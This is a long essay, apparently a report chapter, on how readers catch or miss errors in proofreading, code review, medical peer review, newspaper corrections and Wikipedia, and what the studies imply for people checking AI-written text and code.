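Findings on how familiarity with a text affects proofreading are inconsistent. Harris and Perfetti cite experiments in which reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, and one in which it made people miss more errors. How people got to know the passage seems to matter. Typing it out helped them notice misspellings later, but writing their own essay from its information did not, possibly because typing draws attention to the letters and composing draws it to the ideas.

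People miss errors in their own writing partly because they know it too well. Someone correcting a machine's draft didn't write it, so they should have less of this problem on a first reading, which is a modest argument for having people correct AI text. The advantage probably fades for a user who has asked a model for five versions of a report and read them all.

Mrs. K.'s doctor is a harder case to judge, because the doctor has never seen the note but knows what it ought to contain. That knowledge is the best defense against the wrong dose, but it could also lead the doctor to read the note as if it mentioned the penicillin allergy. The own-text experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they tested whether people notice wrong letters and words, not missing information such as the allergy.

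### From planted errors to real drafts

Missing evidence can't explain all of the difference between spelling and meaning errors in Shafto's experiment, so defenders of the evidence view have to rely heavily on whether people use the evidence they have.

These catch rates are unlikely to carry over to AI drafts. Shafto's passages had an error about every 15 words, and a reader who keeps finding errors has a reason to go on looking. Harris and Perfetti, whose students met an error every five or six lines on average, presumed that readers would be less attentive if errors were spread more thinly. An AI scribe's note might have one wrong dose in two pages, and the 50 notes before it might have been fine. So 39% could be too high an estimate of the share of deep errors that readers catch in clinical notes.

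The figure could also be too low. Shafto's participants were volunteers correcting passages that nobody was going to use, while a pharmacist checking a prescription knows more and has more reason to care. The planted errors of meaning are also unlike those an AI system would probably make. Few systems would write that snow is "never" building up on a mountain where the ice keeps sliding downhill. Plausible errors like Mrs. K.'s 40 mg are more likely. The short passages in these experiments contain almost none of those, so the results don't show how well people would catch them with the prescription beside them.

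## Code review: what reviewers report and what they miss

Most software teams have a second programmer read each code change before it goes into the product. These reviewers know the subject and share responsibility for the result, so on the expertise view they should do better than Shafto's proofreaders. Yet about three-quarters of the faults they report have no effect on what the program does. Reviewers may be missing the faults that do have an effect, or few such faults may be left by the time they read the code.

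### Evolvability and functional defects

Researchers who study code review divide faults into two groups. An evolvability defect makes code harder to understand, change or extend. A functional defect can make the program fail or do the wrong thing when it runs. This invented function from a clinic's software has both:

```python
def calc(x, y):
    n = 0
    for i in range(1, y):
        n = n + x
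    return n
```

The code should calculate how many tablets to give a patient who takes `x` tablets a day and returns in `y` days. The uninformative names are evolvability defects, and so is the loop, which adds `x` repeatedly when `x * y` would do. The functional defect is in `range(1, y)`, which counts from 1 and stops just before `y`, so the loop runs one time too few. A patient who takes one tablet a day and returns in 30 days gets 29 tablets instead of 30.

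The vague names are surface errors, since a reader can object to them without knowing what the function is for. The loop shows that an evolvability defect can also be deep, because a reviewer has to work out what the loop computes before seeing that it is unnecessary. The two groups also differ in how easy they are to test for. Running the function once with a known answer would expose the missing tablet, but no test of the result would reveal the vague names or the loop.

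### The 75:25 split

Mäntylä and Lassenius based their 75% figure on nine review meetings they recorded at a company that makes engineering design software, and on defect lists from 23 reviews by students on a university course. The professionals reported 388 defects and the students 371. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the professionals' findings and 85% of the students'. When the researchers couldn't tell whether a defect affected function and couldn't ask the programmer, they counted it as functional, so the true evolvability shares may be slightly higher.

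But many of these defects were faults of structure, such as code in the wrong module or a roundabout method where a simple one exists. The rest were problems of layout, such as bad indentation, which made up only about 10% of the evolvability defects, and of documentation, mainly poor names and comments, which made up about a third at the company and almost half among the students. If we count layout and documentation as surface errors and structure as deep, surface errors come to roughly 35% of the genuine defects that the professionals reported, and just under half for the students. This division is rough, since anyone can spot an unused variable, which is a structural fault, while a misleading comment may take understanding to catch.

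Structural faults can also slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, one of them badly structured. Adding features to the badly structured one took 28% longer, and fixing its errors took 36% longer.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) studied the changes programmers made during review, because these can differ from what reviewers say. Of the more than 30 projects it examined that claimed to review all their code, only two did. It classified over 1,400 changes from those two, and again about 75% concerned maintainability and 25% function. Changes to comments in the code made up 20% of the total. Programmers ignored between 7% and 35% of the reviewers' comments, and between 10% and 22% of the changes didn't follow from any written comment. The number of changes didn't depend on who reviewed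 the code, though reviewers may still have differed in the kinds of fault they found.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, who gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 comments from real reviews, only a small proportion were about defects, and most of those concerned minor logic errors. Reviews helped teams share knowledge and produce better solutions more than people had expected. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change is the hardest and most important part of reviewing. This may partly explain why so few comments were about defects, because a reviewer who doesn't quite follow what a change is for can still comment on the names it uses.

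The 75:25 split looks dependable because these studies agree on it, but it describes only the mix of corrections reviewers made, since none of the researchers knew how many functional defects the reviewers had left in the code.

### What testing removes before review

The split does not prove that reviewers miss functional defects, because programmers usually test their code before asking for a review, and testing removes functional defects but not evolvability defects.

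Suppose a program starts with 100 evolvability defects and 100 functional defects, and testing removes 70 of the functional ones. A reviewer who is equally good at finding both kinds, and catches 40% of the remaining defects of each, will report 40 evolvability defects and 12 functional ones. This 77:23 split is almost exactly what Mäntylä and Lassenius found at the company.

In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, the programmers had tested the code before review. The professionals had run quick informal checks. The students, whose grades depended on how few failures the code had, had written automated tests. Reviewers in an earlier study reported a larger share of functional defects, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think this is probably because that code had passed only a minimal set of acceptance tests. Similarly, when reviewers read programs that nobody has yet compiled (translated into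 a form the machine can run), they report large numbers of syntax errors that a compiler would have caught.

Other tools could shift the split the other way. *Concerns identified in code review* (Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, 2022) classified 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven open-source projects. Existing tools that check code without running it could have found 22% of them, and simple new rules could have found another 16%. If a team automated all of these checks, and all of them concerned evolvability, a 75:25 split would become roughly 60:40. Reviewers would then appear more focused on function, even if they read code the same way as before.

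Testing before review can explain why reviewers report few functional defects, but it gives no reason to think that they catch most of those that remain. Tests catch the faults that somebody thought to test for, so the defects that reach a reviewer are probably harder to find than the ones that don't. Any sensible test would catch a program that gives a patient 29 tablets instead of 30, but hundreds of tests may miss a fault that appears only when two people update the same record at once. To measure how many of the remaining defects reviewers catch, researchers need programs whose faults are already known.

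### Reading programs with known faults

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), Basili and Selby used four programs of 145 to 365 lines containing 34 faults. Programmers had made most of the faults while writing the programs, and the researchers planted some of the others. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. Each worked on three programs, using a different method for each.

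For one program, they read the code without running it. They worked out what each small part did, combined the parts into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification, which describes what the program should do. For another program, they had only the specification and tested whether the program behaved as described. For the third, they chose tests that would run every line of the code.

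| Type of fault | Number of faults | Found by reading | Found by testing against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | 8 | 71% | 64% |
| Initialization (a wrong starting value) | 2 | 65% | 75% |
| Interface (a wrong assumption about something outside the module) | 13 | just under 50% | 31% |
| Control (the program takes the wrong path) | 7 | 43% | 67% |
| Data (misuse of a data structure) | 3 | 21% | just over 25% |

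The remaining fault was a misspelled error message, so the experiment can't show whether readers find surface errors more easily than deep ones.

Overall, people found about 54% of the faults by reading, which is better than the 39% of unmarked meaning errors that Shafto's readers corrected. They still missed almost half, even though the programs were short, they had the specification, and the professionals spent an average of two and three-quarter hours on each program. The catch rates in the table also vary so much by fault type that a single figure for "functional defects" would hide important differences. Reading was better than testing at finding interface faults but worse at finding control faults, so a team that tests its code first can still benefit from review.

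The readers found 56% of the faults where something was missing from the code and 54% of those where something was wrong. Omissions were no harder to find than other faults, which supports the evidence view. The specification listed what the program should do, so readers could check the code for each item.

Evidence didn't always help, however. The people who ran tests chose inputs that made 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, but they reported only 70% of those visible faults. They missed the other 30% even though they were looking for wrong output. This is a problem for the evidence view, as is the finding that people who knew Noah built the ark still answered the question about Moses.

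Experience helped a little. Among the professionals, the eight most experienced found about five faults per program and the others about four. Years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found. Across the three methods, the professionals found about half of the faults in a program but believed, on average, that they had found 75%. People who had read the code judged their own success more accurately than people who had tested it.

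The figures come from the 1980s, and the reading method was more thorough than most reviews today. A modern reviewer usually reads a change on screen between other tasks, often without a full specification. But Basili and Selby's programs had no comments, which probably made them harder to read.

### Planted security flaws

More recent experiments use a setting closer to modern review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. At least 105 had three or more years of professional experience. The reviewers didn't know the study was about security.

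Each reviewer read code with one of two flaws. In one version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could change the command by typing the right text, an attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program never checked that the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy was positive. An employee who asked to buy minus five days would receive money instead of paying.

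Both flaws come from a missing check on user input, and reviewers could find either one from the code on the screen. But 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection, and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The catch rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. (The researchers describe it as seven times more likely to be found because they compare odds.) SQL injection appears in textbooks and has a recognizable form, so a reviewer who has seen it before may notice the pasted-in text without thinking through an attack, whereas the line that calculates the price of a vacation looks normal.

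This result complicates the division between surface and deep errors. Both flaws are deep, but one leaves a visible sign for people who have learned to recognize it. The surface view is right that visible signs matter, but what counts as visible depends on what the reader knows, as the expertise view holds. The result also suggests that experts will be much better at catching famous errors than unfamiliar ones of the same kind.

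The researchers also planted an ordinary bug that made the program go wrong in an unusual case. Of the 146 reviewers, 76 found it. They were not clearly more or less likely than the others to find the security flaw, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why people missed the flaw.

Next the researchers told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did. "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices," one participant said. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, although 70 people had missed it the first time. The warning seems to have changed what people looked for without making them more careful in general.

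This part of the experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so a second look could account for some of the gain. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, designed a better test. They divided 150 new reviewers at random into groups and gave them all the same code for registering users of a website. It had two flaws. It could write users' private details into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The table puts the two experiments together:

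| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the 28 who had missed it |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the 52 who had missed it |
| Private details in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%), a separate group |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%), a separate group |

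One sentence of instruction raised the catch rate for the error log from 3% to 46%. The instructed reviewers had the same code and no extra evidence, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they knew much more about security. Many of the uninstructed reviewers could therefore probably have found the flaw but weren't looking for it. Some said afterward that they had concentrated on things like structure and readability. Three thought spotting the weak password protection was somebody else's job, much as Harwood's proofreaders set limits on their own work.

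Reviewers' habit of looking for certain kinds of fault, a version of the surface view, explains these results better than time or evidence does. But even among reviewers who knew what kind of problem to look for, 22 of 41 missed the error log and 16 of 41 missed the password flaw. Seven of those 16 said they lacked the knowledge or experience, which is consistent with the expertise view. Two other groups used security checklists and did no better than the group that had only the instruction.

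Braz and colleagues knew which kind of flaw they had planted, so their results don't show that teams can solve the problem by telling reviewers what to look for. A real reviewer would have to look for security flaws, wrong calculations, missing features and much else, and an instruction to look for everything gives almost no guidance. A reviewer who expects a flaw may also raise more false alarms.

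The experience that helps also seems quite specific. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, and people who usually thought about security when writing it, were more likely to find the flaw, but years of professional experience made no significant difference. Familiarity with the program may matter too. Czerwonka and colleagues report that programmers at Microsoft judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third time the reviewer had worked on it. "Useful" comments include advice on names and structure, so this is weaker evidence about finding functional defects.

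### Reviewing code that a model wrote

AI-written code has a different mix of faults from human-written code, so reviewers' habits may suit it less well. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automatic checking tools on more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. The AI-written code was shorter, simpler and more repetitive than the human-written code. It more often contained unused code and leftover debugging code, and it had more high-risk security flaws, such as passwords written directly into the program. The human-written code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain.

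Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers collected the samples. The human code came from over 17,000 real projects, while the models wrote separate functions from short descriptions. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Tools that never run the code can't check whether it does what somebody wanted, which is often the hardest thing for a reviewer to judge.

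If AI-written code does have fewer evolvability defects, reviewers will have fewer of them to report. Functional defects would then make up a larger share of review comments, even if reviewers caught them at the same rate as before. A manager who saw the split move from 75:25 to 60:40 after the team started using AI might wrongly conclude that review had improved.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since extended to cover 126 studies up to June 2026, found that researchers most often report functional bugs and bugs that make a program unstable. Researchers attribute many of these bugs to hallucination, in which a model invents something, such as a software library. An invented library is a deep error, but it can be caught without a careful reviewer, because the program will usually fail as soon as it tries to use the library.

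Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 programmers and researchers who use AI to write code. Most found syntax errors and other low-level mistakes easy to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing cases where the model had misunderstood the request, relied on an unconfirmed assumption, or left out an unusual case. Misunderstandings were the hardest to fix, and often required writing a new prompt or redoing much of the work by hand. The respondents could describe only the bugs they had noticed, so the survey probably understates how hard the worst ones are to find.

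Only 21% of reviewers found the unchecked number of vacation days, a fault much like an unusual case that a model fails to handle. Researchers planted that fault in code written by people, so the figure is at best a rough guide for AI-written code. But the reason people missed it would apply equally there. The existing code looks fine, and a reviewer has to imagine an input that nobody mentioned.

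In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, which Gao and colleagues cite, 46% of programmers said they distrusted what AI tools produce and 33% said they trusted it. Such distrust resembles the general warning in the 2021 experiment, which helped nearly half of those who had missed the famous flaw but few of those who had missed the obscure one.

The evidence that exposes a misunderstanding is in the request. Basili and Selby's readers had a specification to compare with the code. A reviewer who sees only the code may find that it does something sensible and never learn that the user asked for something else. On the evidence view, reviewers of AI-written code should have the original request and any later instructions that changed it.

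Testing before review also gives less protection when the same model writes both the code and the tests. An AI coding agent can run its own tests and fix whatever fails before a person sees the result, which removes many functional defects. But if the model has misinterpreted the task, its tests may contain the same error. For example, if it treats the clinic's patients as needing no tablet on the first day, it could write a test that expects 29 tablets for 30 days. The function would pass, and a reviewer who saw the passing test would have less reason to check the number of tablets.

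## Peer review and fact-checking: errors that the text alone does not show

People who check a medical paper or a biography rely on their knowledge of research methods, their memory, or another source, because they can't test the text by running it, as a programmer can with a function. In the larger tests with planted errors, they missed half or more of them. They could have caught some of those errors by thinking carefully about the text, but others required a search elsewhere.

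### Fourteen errors in a medical paper

Scientific journals usually ask other researchers to review a paper before they publish it. The BMJ, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers by planting errors in papers, and *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports how 607 of them did. The researchers took three published papers, each describing a randomized trial of ways to organize clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each. The topics, such as medical records, applied to every branch of medicine.

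Reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Shafto's volunteers caught a larger share of errors of meaning, though a sentence about snow is easier to judge than a clinical trial.

In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomization. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so that the groups start out alike. If staff can steer patients into one group, the comparison is no longer fair. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. But Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to find errors about the context of a study.

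This looks like the difference between the two security flaws in Braz and colleagues' first experiment. Biased randomization is a textbook fault, and reviewers know to look for it in the passage on how patients were assigned to groups. Faults of context may not show in any particular passage. To see that a study ignores earlier research, for example, a reviewer has to know that research already or find it.

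The trial's major and minor errors were all faults of method, so comparing them doesn't test the surface view. The trial can't show whether the same reviewers would have found more misspellings. Counting the minor errors as well didn't change the trial's results on training.

Reviewers may also have noticed more than they reported. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the medical researcher Trisha Greenhalgh describes unknowingly taking part in another BMJ test. The journal's former editor, Richard Smith, had written that none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of the eight errors planted in the paper. Greenhalgh had listed three "fatal flaws", told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list.

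But stopping early can't fully explain the low catch rates among the 607 reviewers. Those who didn't reject a paper had no reason to stop after finding a few fatal flaws, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. At least three in ten reviewers didn't recommend rejecting the first paper, although its errors were serious enough to warrant rejection.

### What training changed

After the first paper, the BMJ's researchers gave one group of reviewers a day of face-to-face training and another a package to study at home. Both courses covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. A third group got no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, give the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group went on to find:

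| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Home-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, their advantage was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for reviewers' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

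The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the narrower gap is not a sign that they forgot what they had learned. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. Practice may have helped them, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot without training. Weaker reviewers may also have dropped out. This happened after the first paper, when those who left had found 2.11 errors on average, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

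Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. This counts as an improvement because every paper in the trial deserved rejection. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more sound papers.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials of training, mentoring or feedback for reviewers, including the BMJ's, and found no effect on the overall quality of reviews, though the results varied widely. It also reports that reviews in the BMJ trial took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without.

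The BMJ's reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, and many still overlooked a biased randomization, so a shortage of time is a poor explanation for what they missed. The evidence view is also a poor explanation, because a reviewer could find that error by reading the paper. Some reviewers probably lacked the training in statistics and trial design to recognize it. Others may have had the knowledge but not applied it, like the reviewers who missed a security flaw until someone told them to look for one.

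### The same errors with a different result

Reviewers' expectations also affect how many errors they report. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a paper about a randomized trial, one with a positive finding and one with no difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including the methods section and the planted errors.

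Reviewers detected more errors in the version that found no difference than in the positive version. They also gave the positive version's methods higher scores, although both versions used the same methods, and were more likely to recommend it for publication.

None of the three views predicts this. Both groups of reviewers came from the same journals and were given the same errors, with the same evidence. Perhaps a disappointing result made reviewers suspicious, so they read the methods more critically. Or both groups may have noticed the same faults, and those who wanted to reject the paper had more reason to report them. The same uncertainty applies to the BMJ trial, where reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors. They may have rejected it because of the errors, or looked for errors because they already disliked it.

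On either explanation, a short list of corrections may mean only that the reader liked the conclusion. If the same happens with AI drafts, a user who asks whether a business plan will work will probably find fewer faults in a favorable answer than in an unfavorable one.

### Details that nobody missed

Planted errors are usually wrong statements, but published papers also leave things out. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* examined whether papers described a treatment well enough for someone else to repeat it, and found that 57% did not. Only 6% were unclear about where the treatment took place, but 53% were unclear about what the therapist or doctor did and in what order, and 43% were unclear about the materials involved, such as training handouts.

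Reviewers and editors overlooked most of these gaps. When they noticed one, the authors fixed it before publication only about two-thirds of the time.

Basili and Selby's programmers could check for missing code against a specification, but a reviewer without a list of what a treatment description should contain has nothing to check the paper against. The paper reads smoothly without the missing step, and only someone who tries to carry out the treatment will get stuck.

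### Errors that got past a newspaper's editors

Many errors of fact are much simpler than a flaw in a trial's design. Three researchers at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the paper published from 2020 to 2023. Each concerned an error that had survived editing:

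| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place, organization or similar | 57 | Washington State instead of Oregon |
| Wrong characters with the right sound | 23 | A manager's surname, Honda, in the wrong characters |
| Other wrong word | 41 | "Sales" instead of "operating profit" |
| Wrong number of about the right size | 29 | 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
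| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Number too large or too small by a factor of ten or more | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | "Per barrel" instead of "per gallon" |
| Error affecting a whole phrase | 30 | A claim that someone imposed sanctions on Deloitte, instead of criticizing KPMG |
| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st" instead of "November 1st" |

Some of these errors began as typing slips. A person typing Japanese enters the sound of a word and chooses the characters from a list, and one wrong choice produces a different but real surname. The slip is as minor as a typo, but it causes a deep error because nothing in the sentence shows that this manager writes the name with other characters.

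Only four of the 234 corrections concerned grammar, which gives limited support to the surface view that editors clean up the language and let wrong facts through. A newspaper has little reason to print a correction for a clumsy phrase that misled nobody, so surface errors could have survived editing without appearing among the corrections.

Published corrections also include only errors that somebody later noticed. People whose names are wrong will probably complain, but a small company's capital may stay wrong forever because few readers know the right figure. Errors in names may therefore be overrepresented. The corrections don't record how many factual errors editors caught before printing, so they can't show what share editors catch.

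Iwamoto and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find such errors without consulting any source. They planted seven of these types of error in Nikkei articles and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 six worked examples. The model marked 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong, for an F1 score of 52%. On 147 real errors taken from the corrections, its F1 score was 17%, a drop like the one in AI code review.

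The researchers sorted the planted errors by what a reader would need to find them. The models did best when the surrounding text exposed the error, and much worse when finding it required knowledge of the world. However, they did relatively well on wrong units and orders of magnitude even when the text contained no clue, probably because such mistakes often produce absurd claims, like a record human body weight of 635 grams.

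OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and a newer one may remember more facts. But if an article gives an obscure firm's capital as a plausible 30 million yen when it is actually 35 million, skill in reading won't reveal the error. Someone, or some system, has to look up the figure. Errors like this are the strongest support for the evidence view, although this experiment didn't compare checkers who had the sources with checkers who didn't.

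### False claims in Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides more evidence about whether people do look things up, because its volunteer editors can consult anything on the internet and the site records what they change and when. One early case fits the surface view. In May 2005 someone posted a biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that falsely presented him as a suspected assassin. A volunteer edited the page three days later, but the false claims stayed up for four months. *officialwire rectify the article* (2005) quotes Seigenthaler's complaint that the volunteer had corrected only the misspelling of the word "early".

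Wikipedia's volunteer editors did far better in a test by the professor Alexander Halavais. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes the errors he planted as deviously subtle. For example, he wrote that the film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing and that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Editors removed all the errors within three hours. However, an editor who finds one suspicious change can check the same person's other changes, so finding one error may have exposed the rest.

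The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to reduce this effect by making the edits harder to trace. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) used false claims about philosophers to measure how often editors quickly correct small inaccuracies. *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, also by Magnus, lists 36 of these claims and what happened to each. Within two days, editors had removed 15 and marked three as needing a citation. They left the other 18 alone, including the false claim that Bertrand Russell published a volume of poetry under the name Christian Bellows.

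*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but this covers only the 18 claims that drew a response, half of the total. Of those, 16 drew it within nine hours. Editors apparently watch recent changes, and a claim that gets past them can stay for a long time.

Most of the editors also probably didn't check the facts. One removed a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings after three minutes and sent a standard message warning against adding unsourced material. Another deleted a nickname that Martin Heidegger's colleagues had supposedly used, saying it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion", a reason that would apply equally to a real nickname.

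Despite Magnus's precautions, ten of the 15 removals came in three runs, each by a single editor who undid several of the false claims. These editors were responding to a suspicious contributor as much as to the claims. Magnus planted no true but unsourced statements for comparison, so the results don't show whether editors were more likely to remove false claims than other new, unsourced ones.

Whether an editor catches a false claim can depend on chance. Magnus had written, falsely, that David Hume wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol, and nobody objected for two days. Then a vandal turned a few sentences of the article into obscene nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately, and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation. Hsu and Kaiser found that a surface error can distract readers from a deep one in the same sentence, but here the vandalism brought in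 an editor who also noticed the false claim.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and reported "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia and its community had changed.

Other errors appear in an article without anyone editing it. When a journal retracts a paper, previously sound citations to it become misleading. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that a study led by Haohan Shi of Northwestern University found 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Just over half dated from before the retraction, and the median time to correct these was 3.68 years. Another fifth were added after the retraction and carried no warning, so whoever added them had overlooked or ignored it.

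### Looking up and recognizing

To catch an error that only a source exposes, a checker has to look up the claim and then recognize that it doesn't match. The catch rate is therefore

share of errors looked up × share recognized once looked up

If someone opens the sources for 3 of 20 false claims and recognizes every mismatch, the catch rate is still only 15%.

When a citation of a retracted paper goes uncorrected, the reason is almost always that no one checked it. A retraction notice is public and takes no expertise to understand, so nearly anyone who looks will recognize the problem. Yet the median correction time was 228 days for citations in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences. Since notices are no harder to read in biology than in physics, the delay probably depends on how often someone has a reason to look. Shi considers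 it unrealistic to expect editors to keep checking every citation by hand, but software can compare citations with a list of retractions.

The effort of looking explains why people don't fully check an article, as the surface view holds, but looking up one retraction takes very little time. People also need some reason to doubt a claim before they check it, and a plausible citation doesn't give them one. The professional fact checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew observed routinely left a website to see what other sources said about it, even without a reason to doubt it, and they judged sites better than historians who stayed and read closely.

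In the BMJ trial, much of the failure was in the second step, since reviewers read about a biased randomization and didn't recognize what was wrong. Some reviewers also searched the literature, which nobody had asked them to do, and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Comparing the two versions of a paper would have exposed every planted error. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers realized that someone had deliberately corrupted the paper and searched harder for errors, but others assumed that a published paper must be good.

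Checkers miss some of these errors because they are hard to recognize and others because nobody looked. A result like Magnus's, where half of the claims survived, can't show how much each cause contributed. An experiment could separate the two by giving one group of checkers the relevant source for every claim and leaving another group to find the sources themselves. If the first group caught nearly all the errors, the main problem would be that checkers don't look.

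The same two steps apply when a person checks an AI answer that comes with citations. Suppose a model's answer says that a drug prevents strokes, and cites a trial. A quick search will show whether the trial exists, but the user has to read the paper to learn whether it supports the claim, and has to think to check whether the journal has retracted it. A user who stops after the search will catch an invented reference but accept a real trial that found the opposite.

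This user also has less help than a reader of Wikipedia. In his blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls a talk in which Jim Hendler argued that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its community changed its practices to address some of the worries about it. Magnus adds that a system like ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. In a private chat, no editors check the answers or ask for citations.

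## Whether fluent, confident AI text hides its errors

Someone who reads only a chatbot's answer often has little to judge it by except how well it reads, and most AI text reads well. If the surface view is right, this fluency should make false statements harder to catch. But editors who find machine phrasing slightly unnatural may slow down and find more errors. Experiments with chatbot answers mostly support the first idea. Experiments with translations seem to support the second, but not once we consider which errors the editors fixed.

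### Confident and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments with the models of 2023. In the first, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) checked 900 texts for ten types of error, including bad grammar, repetition, false statements and refusals of reasonable requests. Most of the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. Other crowdworkers rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these scores the most. False statements lowered them much less, and so did inconsistency, which means misrepresenting something in the request, such as a fact in an article to be summarized.

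General impressions also affected the search for errors. The researchers paired some answers with the wrong question, which made them off topic but no less true, yet crowdworkers marked them as less factual.

The second experiment varied the tone. The researchers told models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and unsure, without telling the crowdworkers. They also asked for simple or complex language in some answers. There were 1,500 answers in all. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Each cell below gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers marked an error, followed by the share in which the researchers found one.

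| Tone | False statements | Inconsistency with the request | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 2.3% / 4.2% |
| No instruction | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 3.2% / 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 1.2% / 10.5% |

The assertive answers contained the most false statements, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Dividing the first figure in a cell by the second gives the highest possible catch rate, since crowdworkers can't have caught more errors than they marked. For false statements, that maximum is 57% in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones.

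These ceilings are rough because the researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so 24.6% is about 14 answers. In the first experiment, the researchers also combined four people's judgments by majority vote. If they did the same in the second, individual crowdworkers may have caught more than the ceilings suggest.

The evidence view does not easily explain the figures for inconsistency. Crowdworkers could see the request, including any article to summarize, yet the ceiling fell from 58% in cautious answers to 13% in assertive ones. They apparently used the evidence less when an answer sounded confident.

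Lack of time probably contributed to the low rates overall. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a pair typically took them less than three minutes. Their instructions were to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they can't have looked up many in that time.

Repetition doesn't fit the surface view neatly either. Any reader can see it, but crowdworkers missed more of it when the tone was assertive (although 10.5% is only about six answers). A confident tone seems to improve people's impression of the whole answer, which makes them less likely to mark several kinds of error. Complex language didn't have this effect on false statements, where the ceiling was 24% in complex answers and 20% in simple ones.

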